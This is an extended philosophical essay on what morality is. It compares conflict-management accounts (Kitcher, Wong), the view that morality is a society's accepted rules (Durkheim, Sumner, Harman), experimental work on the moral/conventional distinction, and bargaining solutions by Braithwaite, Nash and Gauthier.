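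Kitcher thinks a moral code succeeds if it fulfils such functions more thoroughly and efficiently than the code before it. He thinks there is no ideal code for people to approach, just as there is no ideal transport system.

Kitcher's account runs into difficulty when the functions conflict. Letting talented people flourish tends to produce inequality, which makes it harder to respond to everybody's wishes. He would emphasize the original function more and aim at an equal opportunity for everyone to have a worthwhile life. But he offers this only as a proposal, because he thinks no philosopher can settle such questions alone and people have to settle them together. He also accepts that some of these conflicts may have no resolution. In that case, two traditions could both go on making progress forever without coming to agree.

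### Wong on many acceptable moralities

Wong reaches a similar conclusion and develops it much further. In an interview with Richard Marshall, he says morality has two functions. It promotes and regulates cooperation between people without depending on force, and it brings some order to motives that may conflict within each person, including concern for oneself and concern for others. So a morality succeeds if it deals adequately with trouble both in society and in the individual.

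Wong compares moralities to bridges. Bridges exist only because people wanted to cross rivers, but nobody can design a good one at whim, because it has to do its job with the materials available. The materials of morality are human beings, who have both selfish and generous tendencies, probably inborn. Several designs will work with these materials, but many will not.

He thinks every adequate morality has to include at least three things:

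- **Reciprocity.** People should return good for good. Cooperation often goes against self-interest, and a norm of reciprocity relieves some of the strain.
- **Justifiability to the governed.** A morality may not subordinate some people's interests on the basis of falsehoods, such as the natural inferiority of a race or the natural incapacity of women. Wong derives this from the idea that morality developed as a largely voluntary way of cooperating, which people can accept without being forced or deceived.
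- **Accommodation.** People should be willing to stay on constructive terms with those they seriously disagree with. Even people with the same values interpret and rank them differently, so cooperation would be under impossible strain if it always required agreement.

Many codes fail these tests, but more than one passes. In *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, Wong (2023) concludes that there is a "bounded plurality" of true or most justified moralities. This makes him a relativist, since he follows his teacher Gilbert Harman in defining relativism as the view that there is no single true morality. But Wong does not hold that every society's morality is as good as any other, or that people are subject to a morality because they belong to a group.

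His main example is the contrast between moralities centred on relationships and moralities centred on rights. In the film *A Great Wall* (1986), a Chinese American family visits relatives in China. The daughter of the Chinese family learns about privacy from her American cousin and then objects when her mother opens and reads her mail. The mother is baffled that she should need permission to find out what is going on in her daughter's life.

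Either view could be part of a morality that works. If relationships come first, the daughter's interests still matter, but the family always tries to reconcile them with everyone else's. If rights come first, she decides some parts of her life for herself. She and her mother could both value the mother's care and the daughter's independence but rank them differently. Each kind of morality also needs something from the other. Wong points out that people in the United States have often denied rights to groups they had no caring or respectful relationship with, so valuing relationships can help protect rights.

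Wong's three requirements do not settle the dispute over the letter. Under either morality, the daughter can repay the care she has received, and she and her mother can stay on good terms while they disagree. Justifiability to the governed does rule out defending the mother on the ground that girls are by nature unable to judge for themselves, because that is false. But if she reads the mail because she thinks a family should share its life, there may be no fact that proves her wrong.

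Wong also finds relationship-centred moralities in the Ubuntu ethics of southern Africa, among many Native American peoples, and in the work of Western feminists who write about care, so the disagreement is not simply between China and the West.

Wong's opponents, whom he calls universalists, think there is a single true morality, and they can say that people disagree because some are ignorant or biased. Wong accepts that this is often so. Successful people, for instance, easily forget the help they received and conclude that everyone earns their own fate. But he denies that error explains all serious moral disagreement. He has studied the Confucian tradition and does not find its best versions mistaken, and he thinks the same of the best versions of some Western ethics. He adds that he is not at all sure he fully understands the matter.

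It seems to me that universalists have a better reply. Suppose Wong is right that several moralities fit both the functions of morality and the facts of human nature. It doesn't follow that several are true if something else could rule out all but one. A universalist who thinks that people have a right to privacy whatever purpose morality serves will say that something else does. So the argument for a bounded plurality depends on the functional definition and cannot also be used to support it.

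### Conflict within one person

Wong felt the conflict between relationships and rights in his own life before he treated it as a philosophical problem. He grew up in a Chinese American family in the Midwest, and his mother once told him that she did not understand the American obsession with happiness. She thought the most important thing was to fulfil one's responsibilities, above all to one's family. He was torn between agreeing with her and wanting to be free to pursue happiness.

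The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* that real goods can be incompatible. Liberty and equality are both worth having, for example, but more of one may mean less of the other, and no amount of wisdom can secure both in full. If so, a person can be torn between two values without being confused about either.

This depends on there being more than one basic value. *Monists* believe there is only one, such as happiness, and that friendship or knowledge matters only as a means to it. *Pluralists* believe there are several and that they cannot be reduced to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* describes an argument for pluralism that Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams based on regret. Someone who takes twenty pounds instead of ten has no reason to regret the ten. But a woman who gives up a career to nurse her father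 may reasonably regret the career, even if she is sure she chose rightly. If both options were amounts of the same thing, the larger amount would make up for the smaller.

Monists can say that she regrets losing particular pleasures that nursing does not provide, although pleasure is the only thing of value in either life. Regret is some evidence for pluralism, but it is not decisive.

If the pluralists are right, some people will have something to regret under any morality. At most, a morality can help people choose and live with the choice, which is another reason to say that morality "manages" conflicts.

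Wong's second function leaves the boundary between morality and prudence rather vague, since he allows that a morality can specify what makes an individual's life worthwhile. One could sharpen the boundary by counting as moral only those inner conflicts in which someone else has a claim. That would include Wong's own conflict and exclude the choice between a holiday and a pension, but it would also exclude Kant's duty to develop one's talents.

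### Moralities that fail at their task

A defender of the strong thesis who compares the feuding families' honour code to a diseased heart has to explain what moral codes are for.

Kitcher holds that functions arise from problems, whether or not the people who face the problems understand them. In *Afterthoughts. Reply to Comments*, Kitcher (2012) responds to Kim Sterelny, who thinks that explicit moral rules have on the whole been a bad thing. Kitcher agrees that moral rules have warped people and divided them. But he regards these effects as distortions of a project that began as a remedy for altruism failures, and he could say the same of the honour code.

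This reply depends on a claim about prehistory that little evidence supports. According to a review of *The Ethical Project* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, norms might instead have begun as ways to avoid disgusting one's companions at meals, or to avoid poisons and parasites. Braddock and Rosenberg (2012) propose that ethics emerged as solutions to other, equally basic problems, which our ancestors had to solve much earlier.

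Kitcher answers that altruism failures were part of all those problems, since they limited how well people could work together on anything. This answer makes his history harder to refute, but it also makes the function he gives morality less distinctive, because rules for a hunting party would have the same function.

Wong's comparison with bridges offers a reply that depends less on prehistory. A badly designed bridge is still a bridge, and people can see what it is for without knowing who built the first one. Likewise, the honour code may be a morality in the descriptive sense but fail Wong's standard for an adequate one. It may also manage some conflicts, for instance by keeping the peace within each family. A code that had never helped to manage any conflict, and that nobody had ever expected to, would be a difficult case for the strong thesis. Most actual moralities are not like that,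 so the objection from harmful moralities is weaker than it first appears.

### Does the origin of morality bind anyone?

Even if Kitcher is right about how ethics began, it does not follow that anyone ought to obey it. People may have invented prayer to bring rain, but that is no reason to pray. David Hume asked how anyone could get from statements about what is to a conclusion about what ought to be. Cailin O'Connor and colleagues accused Kitcher of trying and failing to do this.

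Kitcher replies that nobody is in the position Hume's question supposes, because people never start with facts alone. They grow up with a mixture of factual beliefs and moral commitments, which they revise as they learn more, including about history. Someone who already cares about fairness may learn, for example, that a custom she took for granted began as a way of excluding people. This gives her a reason to change her mind about the custom, even though she has not derived a value from a fact.

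Kitcher also distinguishes following the rules one happened to be taught from adopting rules that would improve on them. So even if a rule is old, or people feel bound by it, that does not settle whether they should keep it. He asks those who reject ethics altogether what the alternative is. As far as he can see, it is to return to the tense and limited social life that ethics allowed our ancestors to escape.

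That is a good answer to someone who wants everybody to give up ethics, but Baier's scoundrel wants everyone else to keep practising it. He can agree with all of Kitcher's history and still take the water.

Wong concedes more in *Natural Moralities* (2006), where he grants that reason does not require each individual to care about moral reasons. He claims only that human beings in general must be able to care about them, since otherwise morality could not perform its function. He also thinks that some, but not all, ways of flourishing involve a commitment to morality. So on his view the scoundrel may be making no mistake in reasoning, although the people he cheats still have good reason to condemn and stop him.

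Wong's answer seems the more honest one. A definition of morality explains what moral rules are, and we have no particular reason to expect it to persuade a scoundrel too. But anyone who thinks that moral rules give every rational being a reason to obey will find his answer too weak.

### Does success presuppose values?

Moonan's more serious complaint about Warnock was that words such as "betterment" and "going badly" are not neutral descriptions, since people can disagree about whether a change is for the better, or even think it wrong. Much the same could be said of peace in Hobbes and benefit in Baier. If a conflict account has to assume that peace or welfare is good, it seems to be a fixed-value account after all.

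In the prisoner's dilemma, both neighbours prefer the outcome in which they each get 3 to the one in which they each get 1, whatever their values are. An onlooker can therefore call their agreement a success by their own standards, without assuming that peace or welfare is good. Similarly, if two duellists love fighting but hate guns, a rule that restricts them to swords is a success if both prefer it, even though it does not bring peace.

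This works only when some arrangement is better for everyone. Buchanan (2012), in *The Open-ended Normativity of the Ethical*, discusses a case where there may be no such arrangement. Suppose a ruling elite ignores everyone else's wishes and punishes protest so harshly that nobody resists. If the function of ethics is to avoid the social harms of altruism failures, such as fighting and constant peacemaking, the elite may have fulfilled it. Kitcher says that the elite has treated only the symptoms, because the altruism failures are still there. But Buchanan objects that wanting to remedy these failures for their own sake, even when they do little harm of this kind, looks very much like a moral commitment, in which case Kitcher would be explaining morality by assuming some of it.

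Kitcher denies that identifying limited altruism as a problem requires a moral judgment. He compares it to a disease, and the social tension it causes to the pain of that disease. A doctor can identify a disease without judging anyone morally, and Kitcher thinks the same is true here, because limited altruism would frustrate almost anyone, whatever they wanted. He argues that people in the small bands where ethics began could deal with it only by attending to everyone's wishes.

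Buchanan's point about those bands is hard to answer. On Kitcher's account, everyone's wishes counted because the group needed everyone's cooperation and each adult could threaten to withhold it. In a very unequal society, most people can't make that threat effectively. Buchanan suggests that people may have come to value one another's wishes by reasoning about their norms, and Kitcher admits that he had given too little attention to moral reasoning. But if that is what happened, the grounds for condemning the elite come from this reasoning rather than from the original function.

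Wong has a related problem. A society might cooperate smoothly because its lowest caste believes a false story about why it deserves its position. The society's moral code works if cooperation is the only test. Wong can reject the code only because he makes it part of the definition of morality that people accept it without being forced or deceived. The strong thesis relies on a similar condition, that rules must give some weight to each party's values.

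So conflict accounts probably do need a minimal fixed value, which is that what each party cares about should count for something. It does not require people to care about peace, happiness or privacy.

They also need to say who the parties to a conflict are. Kitcher tells the story of John Woolman, an eighteenth-century Quaker whose employer asked him to draw up a contract for the sale of an enslaved woman. Woolman did it, felt uneasy afterwards, and spent much of his life campaigning against slavery. Many of his contemporaries did not think it was a failure to ignore the wishes of enslaved people. They could have accepted that morality manages conflicts between parties while denying that enslaved people were parties.

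## The view that morality is society's rules

On the *society's-rules view*, what is moral in a society is what its accepted rules require. John Woolman's neighbours in colonial New Jersey broke no accepted rule when they bought and sold people, so on this view they did nothing immoral, at least until enough people agreed with Woolman that it was wrong. Like a conflict account, this view treats morality as social, but it offers no obvious way to criticise a society's rules.

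### Durkheim, Sumner and Benedict

Durkheim identified a society's morality with the rules it enforces. In a 1906 paper, he argued that the blame for breaking a moral rule comes from the rule rather than the act, since people blame a murderer and decorate a soldier for much the same act of killing. Breaking a rule of hygiene is different, because the illness that may follow results from the act itself. Durkheim also thought that moral rules hold a society together, an idea that Barrett compares with current evolutionary theories of morality.

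The American sociologist William Graham Sumner used the word *mores* for customs that people believe to be good for their society. A chapter of his book *Folkways* (1906) is titled "The Mores Can Make Anything Right and Prevent Condemnation of Anything". In the essay *The Mores of the Present and the Future* (1909), Sumner wrote of our own mores that "we can hardly criticise them, for they are our law of right". On this view, people grow up with their mores and have no independent standard for judging them.

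Sumner thought the custom of destroying a man's property after his death, so that he could use it in the next world, was harmful because it left the living poorer. So he could judge a custom by its effect on welfare, but not by right and wrong, which he took to be part of the custom itself.

In 1934 the anthropologist Ruth Benedict called morality a convenient term for "socially approved habits". In 1947, during the United Nations debate about universal human rights, the American Anthropological Association declared that there is no way to show that one culture's values are better than another's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism*, anthropologists have never all agreed with this, and some have since campaigned for human rights.

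### Made by society, and right for its members

Moralities are clearly social products. People make them, teach them to their children and punish those who break them. The claim that a society's rules are right for its members goes further. Medicine is a social product too. For centuries European doctors agreed that bleeding was good for a fever, but their agreement did not stop it from weakening their patients.

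Differences between societies do not establish the further claim either. In *What Is Moral Relativism?* (1978), Gilbert Harman, Wong's teacher, gives the example of driving. People ought to drive on the left in England and on the right in France, but both duties may follow from one principle, that people should drive on the side set by local law and custom. Many differences in etiquette, property and family duties could be explained in the same way. A relativist needs a case in which two people are subject to different moral demands and the difference is not explained by a deeper moral demand that applies to both.

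Harman thinks there are such cases, but he finds it implausible that an act is wrong whenever the agent's group thinks it wrong. He adds that this view is not clearly relativist, since it looks like a moral principle that applies to everyone.

In *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished *positive morality*, which the members of a society accept and share, from *critical morality*, the general principles people use to criticise social institutions, including positive morality. Hart was arguing with the judge Patrick Devlin, who thought a society could use the criminal law to protect its shared morality. One practical question was whether sex between men should remain a crime in England. Widespread disapproval of it was part of English positive morality, but an opinion poll could not settle whether that disapproval justified prison, which was a question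 for critical morality.

A single principle is enough to find fault with an accepted rule, so critical morality need not be a complete code that all rational beings would endorse. The society's-rules view cannot include such principles unless the society already accepts them, in which case they are part of its positive morality. A conflict account can include them because it lets us judge accepted rules by whether they do their job of managing conflicts between values.

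### Harman's implicit agreement

Harman set out his own theory in a 1975 article, which later appeared in Spanish as *Una defensa del relativismo moral* (2015). He argues that morality arises when people reach an implicit agreement about their relations with one another, like the unspoken agreement between Hume's two rowers. The agreement exists as long as each member of a group intends to keep to certain principles on the understanding that the others intend to do so too, and anyone who lacks this intention is outside the agreement.

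A dog can be big compared with chihuahuas and small compared with dogs in general, and it makes no sense to ask whether it is simply big. Harman thinks the same is true of the judgment that somebody ought to do something. He gives it the form

> Ought (A, D, C, M)

A is a person, D is an act, C is the set of relevant considerations, and M is A's motivating attitudes. Harman takes these attitudes to be intentions to keep an agreement. The formula means roughly that, given M and C, D is the act that A has the best reasons to do.

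Harman imagines a contented employee of Murder, Inc., who grew up respecting the "family" and despising everyone else. He has been assigned to kill a bank manager called Ortcutt. If someone told him he ought not to do it, he would laugh, because nothing he cares about gives him a reason to stop. Harman concludes that saying he morally ought not to kill Ortcutt would be a misuse of language. We can still call him a criminal, call the killing terrible and send for the police.

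Most people would surely say that the killer ought not to do it. Harman's conclusion depends on his assumption that reasons for acting come from a person's aims, desires or intentions, and he does not argue for this assumption in the article. Kantians think reason alone can give someone a reason to act, so they can say that the killer has a good reason to stop and ignores it.

The theory offers an explanation of why most people treat the duty not to harm as stronger than the duty to help. Most people think, for example, that a doctor should save as many patients as possible, but may not cut up one healthy patient to save five others with his organs. Harman's explanation is that people reached the moral agreement by bargaining. Rich and poor, strong and weak all gain from a rule against harming one another. A strong rule of mutual aid would demand much of the rich and strong and bring them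 little, so the parties settle for a weaker one. This explanation works better for money than for organs, because the rich may also need transplants and would gain from a rule that provided them.

Harman's view is close to a conflict account because it treats morality as a compromise, reached by bargaining, between people who want different things. But he sets no minimum that each of them must get.

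### A caste rule at the well

Suppose the village with the well has two castes. The upper caste draws water all day. The lower caste may come only after dark, when the water is low and muddy, and anyone who comes earlier gets a beating. Nobody has fought over the well for two hundred years. The lower caste would like clean water but has stopped asking for it. One day a lower-caste woman draws a bucket at noon for her sick son.

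Durkheim could record the rule as part of the village's morality, because the village enforces it. Someone who also thinks a society's rules are right for its members has to say the woman did wrong.

On Harman's theory, the verdict depends on her intentions. If she has obeyed only to avoid a beating, she was arguably never a party to the agreement, and it gives her no reason to stay away from the well at noon. If she has kept the rule as her part in a shared arrangement, she has broken it, but she may still have done what she ought to if the arrangement also includes a strong enough duty to care for the sick.

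A defender of a conflict account would look at how the rule treats the two castes' claims to the water. The rule prevents fights only by making the lower caste afraid to press its claim. If the whole code gave no weight to what lower-caste people care about, the strong thesis implies that it would not be a morality for them, even if upper-caste people were considerate to one another. Most real codes are less extreme. If the village also forbids killing lower-caste people and guarantees them some water, its code may count as a morality with a bad rule.

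The strong thesis alone does not establish that the rule is bad, because it requires only "some weight" and muddy water is better than none. The woman needs a further principle about how much weight is enough or, if the upper caste claims that her touch pollutes the well, one like Wong's ban on subordinating people on the basis of falsehoods. But she can at least complain that the rule neglects her side of the conflict. On the society's-rules view, that complaint has no force until the village accepts it.

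### Reformers

If accepted rules determine what is right, then anyone who calls them wrong is mistaken by definition. Woolman would have been wrong about slavery when he started campaigning against it, and would have become right only when he had persuaded enough people.

Durkheim wanted to avoid this result. He argued that Socrates broke the rules of Athens but understood better than his judges what morality the changing city needed. On this view, a reformer can be right before most people agree. But a society can also change for the worse, and someone who correctly sees that his country is preparing to persecute a minority is not a moral reformer for saying so.

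Harman imagines two societies in which everyone, including the slaves, accepts hereditary slavery. In one, other parts of the moral agreement count against slavery, but people don't notice because they believe a myth that slaves are less than human. A reformer there can be right by the society's own principles. In the other, nothing in the agreement counts against slavery. Outsiders can call that society unjust, but Harman thinks it would be out of place to say its slave owners acted wrongly in keeping slaves. He doubts that such a society is likely, since treating people differently because of their birth is arbitrary, but he accepts that habit and the owners' desires could outweigh this.

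In the 1978 paper, Harman proposes that a moral demand applies to people only if they accept it, or if they fail to accept it because of ignorance, poor reasoning or some mental defect. A demand can therefore apply to a whole society that has never accepted it, so his version deals with reformers better than simple conformity does. But it only helps reformers whose opponents have made some sort of mistake. If slave owners know the facts, reason well and still want slaves, Harman can offer little except that slaves, unlike animals, can organise and threaten to rebel, which gives the owners a reason to make a new agreement.

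On a conflict account, a reformer can object that the rules ignore the slaves' values, even if the owners have reasoned perfectly and do not care about the objection.

### Several groups and several societies

Defenders of the society's-rules view also have to specify which society they mean. Suppose a young man belongs to a pacifist church in a country at war. The country requires him to fight and the church forbids it. If both sets of rules apply to him, he acts wrongly whatever he does.

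Harman can answer that the demands on the young man depend on what he accepts himself. If he accepts only his church's rules, the difficulty disappears. But Harman grants that people typically accept more than one morality. He mentions Antigone, who in Sophocles' play buries her brother against the king's orders. If she accepts one morality that requires the burial and another that forbids it, then "she ought to bury him" and "she ought not to bury him" can each be true relative to one of them. This account describes her conflict accurately but doesn't help her resolve it.

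Disputes between societies raise a similar problem. Suppose a country's rules permit it to dam a river, but the rules of a country downstream that depends on the river forbid the dam. On the society's-rules view, each country is right by its own rules, and there is no further question of who is right. Harman thinks that people who argue about whether an act is wrong presuppose that they accept the same relevant demands. If they discover that they don't, then in his view they have been talking past each other and should stop framing their dispute as one about whether the act is wrong.

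The countries can still negotiate, and any lasting understanding they reach could become a shared morality for later disputes. A defender of a conflict account can agree, but she would add that the countries were already in conflict before they negotiated and lacked the rules they needed for it.

### Rules imposed by force

If enforcement is enough to make a rule moral, an occupying army can create a new morality by enforcing its orders. Durkheim did not quite hold that enforcement is enough, since he thought moral rules must attract people as well as constrain them.

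Most people think that a promise made at gunpoint is not binding. Some critics of agreement theories take this to show that certain moral principles must come before any agreement. Harman replies that these critics confuse an agreement with the ritual of agreeing. A man with a gun at his head can say "I agree" without forming any intention to cooperate. Harman holds that the principle that forced promises are not binding is part of what people have implicitly agreed on.

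His reply is less convincing when the pressure lasts for generations. People who see no prospect of anything better may come to sincerely intend to keep their side of a bad bargain. Harman allows that our own society may contain a class of people in this position. If our society's moral agreement also implies that exploiting people's weakness in this way is wrong, the agreement is incoherent and people have reason to change it. Otherwise, the weak have no complaint under it.

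### Do children distinguish morality from convention?

A society enforces many rules that hardly anyone considers part of morality. A dinner guest who eats peas off his knife breaks a rule, and other guests may let him know it, but he has done nothing immoral. Harman's 1975 article leaves out how morality differs from traffic conventions and etiquette because his thesis about "ought" does not depend on the difference, but anyone who identifies morality with accepted rules has to explain it.

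The psychologist Elliot Turiel thought that even small children understand the difference between moral rules and social conventions. Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg had held that young children treat all rules alike, as demands that adults impose on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes the experiments Turiel and his collaborators ran from the 1970s onwards to test his view.

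An experimenter told a child about somebody who did something wrong, such as hitting another child or wearing pyjamas to school. The experimenter then asked whether it would still be wrong if there were no rule against it, if the principal allowed it, or if it happened in another place or at another time. The child also had to explain why it was wrong.

By their fourth birthday, most children judged the two sorts of act differently. They typically thought hitting was wrong everywhere, even with the principal's permission, because it hurt someone, but that wearing pyjamas to school was wrong only where a rule forbade it. Researchers found the same pattern among adults, in several countries and religions, and in children with autism.

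These results count against the view that "wrong" just means "against our rules". A child who thinks hitting would be wrong even in a school that allowed it is not using the word that way. Turiel thought she could reach this judgment without learning it from adults, by seeing that the victim is in pain, comparing this with what would have happened if the victim had not been hit, and concluding that people should not hit each other. The experiments do not show that hitting really is wrong everywhere, because they are about which judgments are moral ones, and a moral judgment can be false.

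### Harm with permission

Almost all the harmful acts in these studies were things that children do in playgrounds, even when the participants were psychopathic murderers in prison. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, used a wider range of harmful acts. They recruited 1,635 adults online and showed each one two versions of one story. For each version, participants said whether the act was OK and rated how bad it was from 0 to 9.

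Six of the nine sets of stories tested whether permission made a difference. In one, a teacher spanks a boy who keeps hitting other children, either against the law and her principal's orders or with permission from both. In another, a sergeant physically abuses trainee commandos during mock interrogations, either against Pentagon orders or with his superiors' approval.

| Act | "OK" when prohibited | "OK" when not prohibited |
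|---|---|---|
| Abusing military trainees | 9% | 58% |
| Spanking a pupil | 5% | 44% |
| Hitting | 14% | 52% |
| Whipping | 6% | 22% |
| Abusing prisoners | 1% | 15% |
| Pulling hair | 4% | 14% |

If people judge harmful acts independently of authority, permission should have made little difference to their judgments. It made some difference in every story and a large difference in the first three.

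But in four of the six stories, most participants condemned the act even when an authority allowed it. The stories also change more than one thing at a time. A teacher who spanks a boy against orders is also disobeying, so people who see nothing wrong with spanking may object only to the disobedience. Trainees who join a unit where everyone expects rough treatment may have consented to it.

Other stories changed the time or place. In one about slavery, 11% of participants thought it was OK in ancient Greece and Rome, and 7% thought it was OK in the American South. Kelly and colleagues consider this a dramatic difference, and think it confirms a conjecture, inspired by Harman and Bernard Williams, that people do not extend some moral rules to distant societies. But about nine in ten participants condemned slavery in each place. If they had judged each society by its own rules, far more would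 have excused the Greeks and Romans. The order of the two versions also affected the answers in all but three scenarios.

In 2015 Fessler, Barrett and colleagues published another study, with adult examples, that also found large departures from Turiel's pattern. Other researchers have disputed the methods and analyses of both studies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether Turiel's questions identify moral judgments at all.

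### Harmless acts

Turiel's definition of morality also faces the opposite objection, that some people seem to make moral judgments about acts that harm nobody. In the 1980s Richard Shweder and colleagues asked orthodox Hindus in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar about a son who has a haircut and eats chicken the day after his father's death. They considered this a serious moral offence, while participants in Chicago saw nothing wrong with it. Turiel and his colleagues replied that the Hindus did see harm, since they believed the meal would prevent the father's soul from receiving salvation.

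Jonathan Haidt and colleagues therefore asked people in Brazil and the United States about acts meant to be harmless, and checked whether participants thought anyone had been hurt. In one story, a family cooks and eats its dog after a car has killed it. Poorer participants were more likely than richer ones to treat such acts as moral offences, and wealth made more difference than the city they lived in. But Haidt's test for moral offences included a question about punishment, and people also punish breaches of convention. He also did not ask whether permission would make the acts acceptable.

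Berniūnas and colleagues used questions closer to Turiel's in studies published in 2016 and 2020. Participants still judged some acts they considered harmless, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag, in the way Turiel thought distinctive of morality. Such judgments are also hard to reconcile with the strong thesis, unless the neighbours' wish that people not eat dogs counts as one side of a conflict.

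### Law, etiquette and social control

In 1962 the philosopher Abraham Edel complained that anthropologists took morality for granted without analysing it. He warned against "merging the morality concept with social control concepts". Social control includes police, gossip, ridicule and anything else that makes people conform. If an anthropologist calls every enforced rule moral, she can no longer ask which rules the people themselves regard as moral. Anthropologists have since begun to study morality as a subject in its own right. But Klenk surveyed their work in 2019 and found that they still did not readily distinguish moral considerations from prudential or aesthetic ones.

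Conflict accounts have a similar problem distinguishing morality from law. The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry defines morality as a collection of solutions to recurrent problems of cooperation and conflict, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether this definition excludes law. Parking regulations, for instance, manage conflicts over space and give some weight to every driver's wishes, but few people would think it immoral to exceed a ten-minute parking limit by one minute.

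Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961) provides one possible boundary between law and morality, which is that a legislature can repeal a law but nobody can repeal a moral rule by deciding to. Parliament could make it legal to humiliate one's children without making it right. Harman suggests a different boundary, that moral demands have to be acceptable to the people they apply to and legal demands do not. A tourist who sees no reason for a parking rule still has to pay the fine. A conflict account could adopt either condition, but it would then no longer define morality by its task alone.

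Neither condition clearly excludes etiquette, which no parliament can repeal and most people accept. Bernard Gert's idea that nobody can quit morality the way a player can quit a game doesn't obviously exclude it either, because it is hard to live among people and opt out of their manners. It may be a mistake to look for a clean division between moral rules and rules of etiquette. Barrett asks whether customs about what to wear to a funeral might rest on a universal principle against rudeness. If so, a foreigner who wears a red shirt because he doesn't know the custom has only broken a convention, while a cousin who wears one to hurt the widow has wronged her.

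## Bargaining, fair agreement and those too weak to bargain

The neighbours at the well could end their quarrel by taking fifty buckets of water each. They could also end it by giving seventy to the shepherd and thirty to the gardener, if both preferred that to fighting. A conflict account of morality still needs a way to choose among the agreements that everyone could accept.

### The pianist and the trumpeter

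The Cambridge philosopher Richard Braithwaite proposed a method in his 1954 lecture *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*. His example was two bachelors, Luke and Matthew, who live in neighbouring flats and can hear any sound from each other that is louder than ordinary conversation. As The Spectator's *The Calculus of Happiness* (1955) explains, they have the same free hour every day, and each wants to spend it playing his instrument, Luke the piano and Matthew the trumpet. Braithwaite asked how they should divide the evenings.

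He needed a number, or *utility*, for how much each man wants each outcome, and he got it from their attitudes to gambles. Luke most wants to play alone, which counts as 1, and least wants both of them to play at once, which counts as 0. If he would be equally happy with an evening of Matthew's trumpet and with a coin toss between his best and worst outcomes, the trumpet evening counts as 1/2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) gives the full set of utilities:

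| Outcome | Luke's utility | Matthew's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Luke plays alone | 1 | 2/9 |
| Matthew plays alone | 1/2 | 1 |
| Neither plays | 1/6 | 0 |
| Both play | 0 | 1/9 |

Luke and Matthew would each rather play alone than listen to the other, and would rather listen than have both or neither play. Luke most dislikes both playing at once, while Matthew most dislikes silence. Braithwaite assumed that both would play if they could not agree. This is their *fallback*, what each party gets without an agreement. Because it is the worst outcome for Luke but not for Matthew, Matthew can threaten to walk away more convincingly.

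Utilities based on gambles have no common unit, which was also a problem for the friends choosing between a concert and a film. Suppes (1958) explains in *Review of Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* how Braithwaite proposed to create one. Braithwaite compared a cautious strategy, which protects a player against the worst, with one that limits how well the other player can do. He assumed that Matthew and Luke would gain equally by switching from the cautious strategy to the limiting one while the other man stayed cautious. With the utilities in the table, this makes one unit of Matthew's utility worth 1.2 units of Luke's.

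The two men then share the evenings so that they gain equally over their fallbacks. If Luke plays on a fraction *s* of the evenings and Matthew on the rest, Luke's average gain is 1/2 + *s*/2 and Matthew's is 8/9 − 7*s*/9. Setting them equal in Luke's units gives

> 1/2 + s/2 = 1.2 × (8/9 − 7s/9)

and so *s* = 17/43. Out of every 43 evenings, Luke plays on 17 and Matthew on 26.

Suppes admired the project but doubted that the two bachelors would accept the common unit, because Braithwaite defended it mainly with intricate geometry. The Spectator's reviewer worried that either man might have different preferences the next day.

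### Two rules for dividing the water

Other rules do not need a common unit. Suppose the shepherd gets a share *x* of the well's water and the gardener gets the rest. Her utility is *x*, because each extra bucket keeps another sheep alive. His is √(1 − *x*), because he uses the first buckets on the beans he cares about most. A quarter of the water gives him half the utility he would get from all of it. If they fail to agree, they fight over the well and both get a utility of 0.

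In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the agreement that makes the product of the two parties' gains over their fallbacks as large as possible. Here the product is

> x × √(1 − x)

An equal split gives a product of 0.5 × 0.707, or about 0.354. The product is largest, at about 0.385, when *x* = 2/3. At that point, giving the shepherd 1% more water would raise her utility by 1%, but it would also take 2% of the gardener's water and lower his utility by about 1%.

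Nash showed that a few plausible conditions lead to this rule. One is that the parties should not settle for an agreement if another would be better for one of them and no worse for the other. Another is that parties in exactly the same position should do equally well. A third is that the agreement should not depend on the scale of anyone's utilities. If we multiply all the gardener's utilities by ten, every product becomes ten times larger, but the product is still largest when the shepherd gets two-thirds.

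David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), looked instead at how much each party gives up. Each begins by claiming the most they could possibly get, which here is all the water. A party's *relative concession* is the part of that possible gain that they give up. When there are two parties, Gauthier's rule makes their relative concessions equal:

> 1 − x = 1 − √(1 − x)

So *x* must equal √(1 − *x*), which means *x*² + *x* − 1 = 0 and *x* is about 0.62. The shepherd gets 62% of the water and the gardener 38%, and each ends up with about 62% of the utility they first claimed.

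According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nash's rule can make a party worse off when the only change is that new agreements more favourable to them become possible, which never happens with Gauthier's rule. But under Gauthier's rule, some members of a group may want to divide their shares again by the same rule, a problem that Nash's rule avoids. The encyclopedia concludes that no rule is clearly best, and that choosing one commits a theorist to value judgments. *Convention, correlation and consistency* (2021) reinforces this impression by criticising the usual arguments for Nash's rule and finding possible weaknesses in Peter Vanderschraaf's case for an egalitarian alternative.

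The choice makes a great difference to Luke. This table applies all three rules to the musicians' utilities and rounds to whole evenings:

| Rule | Luke's evenings | Matthew's evenings |
|---|---|---|
| Braithwaite | 17 | 26 |
| Gauthier | 16 | 27 |
| Nash | 3 | 40 |

People sometimes give Braithwaite's own division as 27 to 16, but those figures fit Gauthier's rule.

### What a better fallback buys

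Suppose the shepherd finds a stream that would give her a utility of 0.4 without an agreement. Under Nash's rule, the product becomes (*x* − 0.4) × √(1 − *x*), which is largest when *x* = 0.8. The gardener's share falls from a third of the water to a fifth, although the well holds as much water as before and his beans need just as much. Gauthier's rule also raises her share, from 62% to about 77%.

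The shepherd could do just as well without a stream. Suppose her fallback is still 0, but her brother threatens to beat the gardener if he refuses to sign, which lowers the gardener's fallback to −0.5. Nash's rule then gives the shepherd 81% of the water. The gardener accepts these worse terms to avoid the beating, so the brother never has to carry out his threat.

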